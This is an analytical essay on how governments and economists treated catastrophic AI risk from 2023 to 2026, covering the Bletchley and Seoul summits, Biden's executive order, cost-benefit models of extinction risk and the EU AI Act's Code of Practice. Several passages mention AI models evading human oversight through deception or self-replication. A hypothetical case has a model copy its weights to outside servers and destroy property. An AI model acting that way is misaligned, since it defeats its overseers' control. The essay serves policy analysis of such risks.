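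The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the risks of frontier AI to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and sees potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". "Issues of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can shut down, and this vagueness probably helped governments with very different worries to agree. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a human attacker is at least as easy to imagine as a runaway system.

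The governments at Bletchley agreed quickly on a danger because the declaration required almost nothing of them. Its verbs are almost all soft, such as "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". The signatories assign developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encourage them to be open about how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Governments are to build "respective risk-based policies", which may differ with national circumstances, and should consider an approach that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". No country has to pass a law, test a model, admit an inspector or stop a training run. Baruch's stricter proposal in 1946, for a world authority with penalties and no veto, had failed.

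The governments at the summit agreed to keep studying the danger together. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists a "State of the Science" report, led by Bengio, among the summit's results. That report became the *International AI Safety Report*.

The next summit, in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024, made the promises more specific. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. This was the first time leading developers from several countries had jointly accepted a condition under which they would stop. However, the companies would set the thresholds themselves, and no government could penalise them for ignoring those thresholds.

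Ministers in Seoul also described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They said severe risks could come from a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed that statement, but China, one of the two countries that mattered most, did not. Ten countries and the EU separately agreed to work towards a network of public institutes like AISI.

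### An American order under a security law

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Fortune (2023) reported that he had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that his aide Bruce Reed thought it gave him "plenty more to worry about". Sunstein had warned that vivid stories of this kind can distort policy, but most of the order is about subjects other than rogue AI.

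The opening of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists the dangers of irresponsible AI use as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but does not mention extinction. Loss of control appears in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be made very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. As examples, the order says such a model might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from exploiting these abilities.

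A company cannot know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it. Biden therefore used computing power as a temporary test of which models companies had to report:

| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model trained on general data | more than 10^26 operations in total |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10^23 operations in total |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with fast links between machines |

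A cluster at the bottom of the reportable range would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold at full theoretical speed, though real training runs are slower. Officials can check a figure like this before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger because a developer with better methods could produce a more dangerous model with less computing power. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

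Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to cover any tests of the model's usefulness for biological weapons and of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Companies only had to report this information, and could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

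Biden used a security law mainly because Congress had not passed any other law that would do. A president can compel companies by executive order only with a power that Congress has already granted, and Fortune noted that Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, let the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) concluded that Biden was most likely relying on Title VII of the Act, which covers information. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) sharply distinguishes Title VII from Title I, which lets a president order companies to accept contracts. Another part of the order would make cloud providers report foreign customers who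 trained large models, and for this Biden drew on emergency economic powers against foreign hackers.

The choice of law affected the reasons officials could give. The Defense Production Act concerns the ability of American industry to support national defence, which it defines to include military and energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The Act does not mention the survival of humanity, so when the Commerce Department proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024, it had to explain why the Pentagon's suppliers needed them.

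*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, first justifies the reports by military competition. It argues that other countries were building AI into their defences, so American arms makers had to do the same, and the government needed to know which companies could supply them. Officials might also use the reports to decide whether to "stimulate development" of the models, and to check whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against sabotage. Self-replication appears only near the end, in a list of tests that would help the country prepare for foreign adversaries and terrorists. The same reports could thus serve a government worried about losing control of AI or one worried that other countries would build it first.

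The Commerce Department sent the first mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Under the proposed rule, companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that companies "can't grade their own homework", nearly the phrase Sunak had used four days earlier. But Michigan Public (2023) reported that White House officials were leaving broader enforcement powers to Congress.

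Some members of Congress thought Biden had gone too far. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one objected that Congress "wisely has not authorized the Administration" to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and added that "we do not want China on our heels". The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, published an argument that Biden's order exceeded the president's authority under the Defense Production Act. No court had settled the question when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service had pointed out that any later president could do so.

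Biden used a security law to make reporting compulsory within three months, while Sunak had no compulsory reporting. But Biden's requirement depended on a contested reading of that old law and on an order signed by one president.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics in 2023 thought governments were worrying about the wrong risks. In an editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine also helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that, after Sunak's speech, experts similarly complained that he was still focusing too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on the harm AI was already doing.

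The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that extinction would be so severe that critics who want to set it aside carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to examine it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He answered the objection that large enough stakes would justify any restriction by arguing that the probabilities claimed for AI were far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the probability of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI was 5 percent.

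Price makes a good case for taking extinction seriously, but doesn't show how much of a minister's time it should get. He acknowledges that time and money are limited, and argues that people will waste less of them if they work on present and future risks together. Critics could accept all this and still believe that, in practice, talk of extinction crowds out everything else.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity draw people's attention away from its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. One group read five news headlines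 with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

If the critics were right, people who had read about extinction would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences between the two groups in points on the rating scale. "Not significant" means the difference could easily be due to chance, after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

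| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

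The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only result that suggests distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same rating, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Participants in every June group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

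These experiments provide little evidence about governments. Participants could rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, but a minister who spends a parliamentary session on one bill has less time for another. Participants also read the headlines in a few minutes, and Hoes and Gilardi measured their reactions straight afterwards, so the experiments could not detect how years of speeches and lobbying might change a government's priorities. They also did not test the claim that talk of extinction helps technology firms avoid regulation. Hoes described the result carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

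It is hard to show that extinction warnings distracted a government, because that requires comparing its budgets, staff and legislation with what they would have been without the warnings. The official texts of 2023 offer some evidence against a crude version of the claim, in which governments ignored other harms. Biden's order covers discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and Sunak gave AISI bias and misinformation to study. Sunak's speech fits the critics' account better, because he spoke of extinction while declining to legislate. But the reasons he gave were that he wanted to protect innovation and that AI was not yet well enough understood, so he might have declined even if he had not spoken of extinction.

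The extinction warning may also have moved too few voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in what persuades people. Their advice poses a problem for any government that wants consent for strict controls on frontier models, because worries about jobs and mental health would justify rather different laws.

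## Weighing economic growth against a chance of extinction

Strict controls on frontier models would slow growth and perhaps delay medical advances, so a finance ministry will want to know whether the added safety is worth it. Since 2023, several economists and philosophers have tried to answer this, some with methods that governments already use for road safety and air pollution.

### The regulator's method

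Safety regulators value a measure by multiplying the number of people it protects by the reduction in each person's risk of death and by the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life would then be $13 million, though this is not the price of any particular person's life. American agencies estimate the value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

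Suppose that a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In round figures, its value to the United States is

340 million people × $13 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.4 trillion.

If each American life is valued at $13 million, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $4.4 trillion, or $13,000 per American. This figure leaves out everyone abroad and everyone not yet born. The method works only for small changes in risk. If extinction were certain, the same calculation would value preventing it at $4,420 trillion, which is about 150 times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

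In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, counting only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates that put the risk of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI, 5 percent from nuclear war and 3 percent from pandemics. Together these give each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

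Shulman and Thornley estimate that a ten-year package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion and assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Even with a low value of life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7 percent a year), they find the package worth at least $646 billion. About four fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case for the package does not depend on concern for future generations.

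The weak point is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a thousand versions of the world, each consistent with present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Under the same cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. Research funding could plausibly achieve that, but a halt to frontier training would cost far more and so would have to lower the risk by far more.

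### How long to run a dangerous technology

The economist Charles Jones put growth and extinction into one calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that chooses how many years, *T*, to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Society chooses *T* to maximise

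e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Running the AI for one more year adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to well-being, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also exposes all existing well-being, *u*(*c*), to a loss with probability δ. Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss, which happens when

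*u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* ÷ δ.

Whether to run the AI depends on how the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, compares with the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption to be about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, growth divided by risk is ten. On these figures, society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

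How long that takes depends on the form of *u*. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, then *u*(*c*) and the left side of the condition both equal 6 + ln *c*. They reach ten when ln *c* = 4, at about 55 times today's consumption. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

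Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. If risk aversion is 2, then *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, and the left side becomes 7*c* − 1. It reaches ten when *c* = 11/7, or 1.57 times today's consumption. Society reaches that level in 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of 4 percent. Both sets of figures match those in Jones's paper.

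The two answers differ so much because well-being has no ceiling under logarithmic utility, but with a risk aversion of 2 it can never exceed 7, however rich people become. It is already at 6, so even infinite wealth would add only a sixth. In both cases, the AI at first adds 0.10 a year to well-being, against an expected loss of 0.06, which is 1 percent of 6. With logarithmic utility, the gain stays at 0.10, and the expected loss grows with well-being until it matches the gain after 40 years. With a risk aversion of 2, the gain shrinks as people get richer, and within 4.5 years it has fallen to 0.064, which is also the expected loss by then.

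If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side of the condition is five. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. At 1 percent, it should run the AI for 40 years. The answer therefore depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones says that both values are "completely made up".

Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk to accept. With a risk aversion of 2, somebody who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, compared with up to 1.7 percent for somebody at the average. A poor country could therefore reject limits that a rich one wants, even if both agreed about the danger.

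### When AI also prevents deaths

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows faster, but there is a chance that everyone dies immediately. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved |
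|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For a cautious society, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite consumption. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. In slides from November 2025, Jones wrote, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.," meaning that only the total risk matters in this model.

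The model's most doubtful assumption is that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks in the table. Under this assumption, giving the future more weight can also, strangely, raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption and death rates stay the same, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because future people live longer too and their extra years count for more.

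Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are much more cautious. They assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. At their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 percent. They also warn that a few political leaders or company heads with an unusually high tolerance for risk may make the choice for everyone.

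The 0.28 percent depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure well-being, which they set to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, their formula values a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Nobody with such preferences would drive to work for an ordinary wage, because of the risk of a fatal crash. The figure is therefore probably much too low for people who behave as Americans do. Growiec and Prettner do agree with Jones that the answer depends on whether well-being has an upper limit.

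### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will build advanced AI and works out how much a country should spend on making it safer. The comparison that prompted the paper was Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. The model's main assumptions are these:

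| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

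Even with a baseline that gives no weight to future generations, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years to lower the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 percent, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if the country also values one future generation. The average across 10 million simulations was 8.1 percent. The best amount was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

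These percentages are hard to reconcile with the regulator's method. On the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would lower the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. The first dollars spent would achieve more than the average dollar, but each would still buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch in the equations of the March 2025 version, which count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but subtract only one year of lost consumption. If they subtracted all ten years, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending.

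Jones's wider argument could still hold if early spending is more effective than the baseline implies. At $10 million a life, a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by three in a million. The baseline implies a reduction of only about one in a million. Early spending in a field with many cheap, untried ideas might do much better, but there is little reason to expect the same return from further spending once the total reaches $1 trillion.

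### The deaths that delay would cause

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. These deaths are central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to existential risk. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

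In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability *x*, or leads to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. Nearly all of this tolerance comes from the assumption that medicine will defeat ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

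Bostrom does not recommend a 97 percent gamble. In further models, safety research lowers the risk over time, people discount the future, and they are reluctant to risk the years they have for a chance of many more. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety improves quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. Under many of the models' assumptions, he favours developing the technology fast and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system.

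These models overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the people alive. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, a one-year delay has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual rate. The error is smaller for a delay of several decades, because many of today's adults would die of old age in that time.

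The choice of whose interests count matters more than the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves future generations for separate work and says that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent. A reader on LessWrong objected that it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Even among people alive today, the old and the seriously ill have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so a government that chose a date would favour some citizens over others.

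The results of other work on delay also depend on how the model is set up. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets society pause while safety improves. An August 2025 update reported an error in the original code, and with the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Unknown and tiny probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. An official could average over the possibilities. If yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent seemed equally likely, Jones's first model with logarithmic utility would favour running the AI for about seven and a half years. But the equal weights would be as made up as the two figures. Surveys of AI researchers are not much more reliable. Shulman and Thornley, who use one, note that in an earlier survey the answers changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

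One argument for precautionary regulation is that a government often needs to know only that the risk of extinction exceeds some low value. This works well for cheap measures, whose expected benefits exceed their costs on almost any risk estimate that experts take seriously. It works less well for a long halt to frontier training, which could cost trillions of dollars. Such a halt might be justified if the risk is 5 percent but not if it is 0.5 percent, and respectable experts disagree about which estimate is closer.

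A different problem arises when the probability is tiny and the harm is vast. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and that some measure lowers its probability by one in a trillion. The measure saves 10,000 lives in expectation, worth $130 billion at $13 million each. By this reasoning, a government should pay that much for a reduction in risk that nobody could distinguish from zero, and anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could make the same demand. Shulman and Thornley think democracies should not base policy on the value of future generations, partly because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

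Counting only living people limits such demands, because the loss to the United States can then be no more than the $4,420 trillion above. A one-in-a-trillion reduction in the chance of extinction is worth about $4,400. But this approach leaves out what many people think is worst about extinction, that there would be no future generations. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for some protection of the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, but only as much as today's citizens are willing to fund.

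### Whether a rule lowers the risk, and what governments count instead

Even if each percentage point reduction in extinction risk is worth a great deal, a rule that does not reduce the risk provides none of that benefit. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or to military programmes that the pause exempts. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one.

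Sunstein's objection to precaution applies even to a pause that every country obeyed, because the pause could raise the total risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might reduce. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ten-year delay cuts the risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent, while other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The delay removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds about 1, so the total risk falls. If the other dangers were three times as large, the delay would add about 3 points and the total risk would rise.

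In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a finished system repeatedly, launching it sooner if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. This strategy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, even though the tests can distinguish only a terrible system from a tolerable one, not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The benefit disappears if whoever controls the launch ignores the results. A government that makes testing compulsory would therefore also need the power to delay a system that fails.

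None of the main official texts of 2023 and 2024, from Sunak's speech to the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, multiplies a probability of extinction by a value of life. Ministers have been more willing to put figures on growth. When the British government published its AI growth plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, and it valued the gain at up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

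If British officials valued a life at £2 million, an extinction risk of about 0.035 percent a year to the country's 68 million people would cancel the £47 billion annual gain from AI. The comparison is rough, because Britain would face most of the risk from frontier AI whether or not its own firms adopted the technology. Much of the £47 billion might also come from wider use of existing AI, which a limit on training more capable models would not affect.

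## Writing catastrophic risk into law, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that cover loss of control over AI, none of which made extinction its threshold. Legislators had to specify which models they meant and how much harm would amount to a catastrophe, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. Ministers who warned of extinction in 2023 had not needed to specify either.

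A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A company with annual revenue of several billion dollars trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $150 million of computing power, and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. The model copies its weights to outside servers, where the company cannot switch it off. The copies break into other firms' computers and destroy $700 million of property before engineers stop them. Nobody dies or is injured.

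### The EU AI Act

EU lawmakers can act only where the treaties give them a power, and no treaty article gives them one to protect humanity from extinction. They based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them replace differing national rules with common ones so that the single market works. According to a recital (a statement of reasons at the start of the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act aims to stop national differences from hampering trade in AI and to protect the public interest and people's rights equally across the EU. EU lawmakers therefore had to describe a danger from AI as a market problem, much as Biden had needed to explain his reporting rules by the needs of defence suppliers.

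*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the businesses that build on its model.

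Loss of control fits most of this definition, but a model that copies itself to stolen servers does not spread through a chain of customers. The European Commission's *Recital 110* makes it fairly clear that lawmakers meant to include such a model anyway. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that damages a whole city, field of activity or community, but its list of risks is open-ended, so a regulator could still count extinction among them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a later amending law, notes that recitals guide courts and authorities but are not binding on their own.

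Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the version of the law dated July 27, 2026.

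*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists what developers of these models must do. They must test each model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must protect the model and its hardware from intruders and report serious incidents without undue delay. They do not need a licence or anyone's approval before releasing a model.

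The company in the invented case used 20 times the threshold amount of computation, so it would have had all these duties before the escape. Afterwards it would have to report the incident, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and sets no minimum value for the damage.

It is less certain whether the law applies if the model escaped before the company put it on the market. Article 3 leaves out models used only for research and development before that point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can still cover a model used internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model kept entirely for the company's own research could still fall outside the law, even if it is the most capable one the company has.

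### The Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks gives engineers little practical guidance, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The part on dangerous models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, explicitly relies on the precautionary principle. Signatories accept that the principle matters most where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and they agree to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption to identify risks. The Pfizer judgment let officials act on incomplete evidence but not on conjecture. Under that test, a projection from measured trends is easier to defend than a hypothetical scenario about superintelligence.

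According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company must therefore assess loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched.

The company first writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. It tests what the model can do and what it tends to do, then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It may give the estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", rather than as a numerical probability. It must also define measurable levels of dangerous capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and forecast when its models will pass the highest level reached so far. The company may use a different measure for many other risks if levels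 do not suit them, but it must use levels for loss of control.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or the model can get round its safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail.

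Companies had promised something similar in Seoul in 2024, but the Code ties the promise to legal duties enforced by fines. Companies still choose the levels and decide what counts as acceptable, so a careless company could set a level its models would never reach. The AI Office would then have to challenge that company's reasoning, which takes expertise.

In the invented case, the company would have 15 days to report the damage to property and five days to report the escape, because the Code counts a model copying its own weights out of secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the copies had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid or other critical infrastructure, the company would have two days to report it. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

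Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also includes Anthropic, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its alternative way of doing so is adequate.

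The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*), but the Commission could not fine their developers for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance publisher RiskTemplate (2026). The fine depends on whether a company failed to meet the duties, not on the damage, so a company that had met them all could not be fined even if its model escaped.

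The EU's simplification package, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days before the fines did. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but kept the 10^25 threshold, and it gave the AI Office new enforcement powers.

Whether the AI Office can use its powers well depends on its staff. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They pointed out that Britain's AISI, which has no law to enforce, had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying them well and hiring them fast.

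### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California had meanwhile tried to go further than the EU. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, along with expensive modifications of such models.

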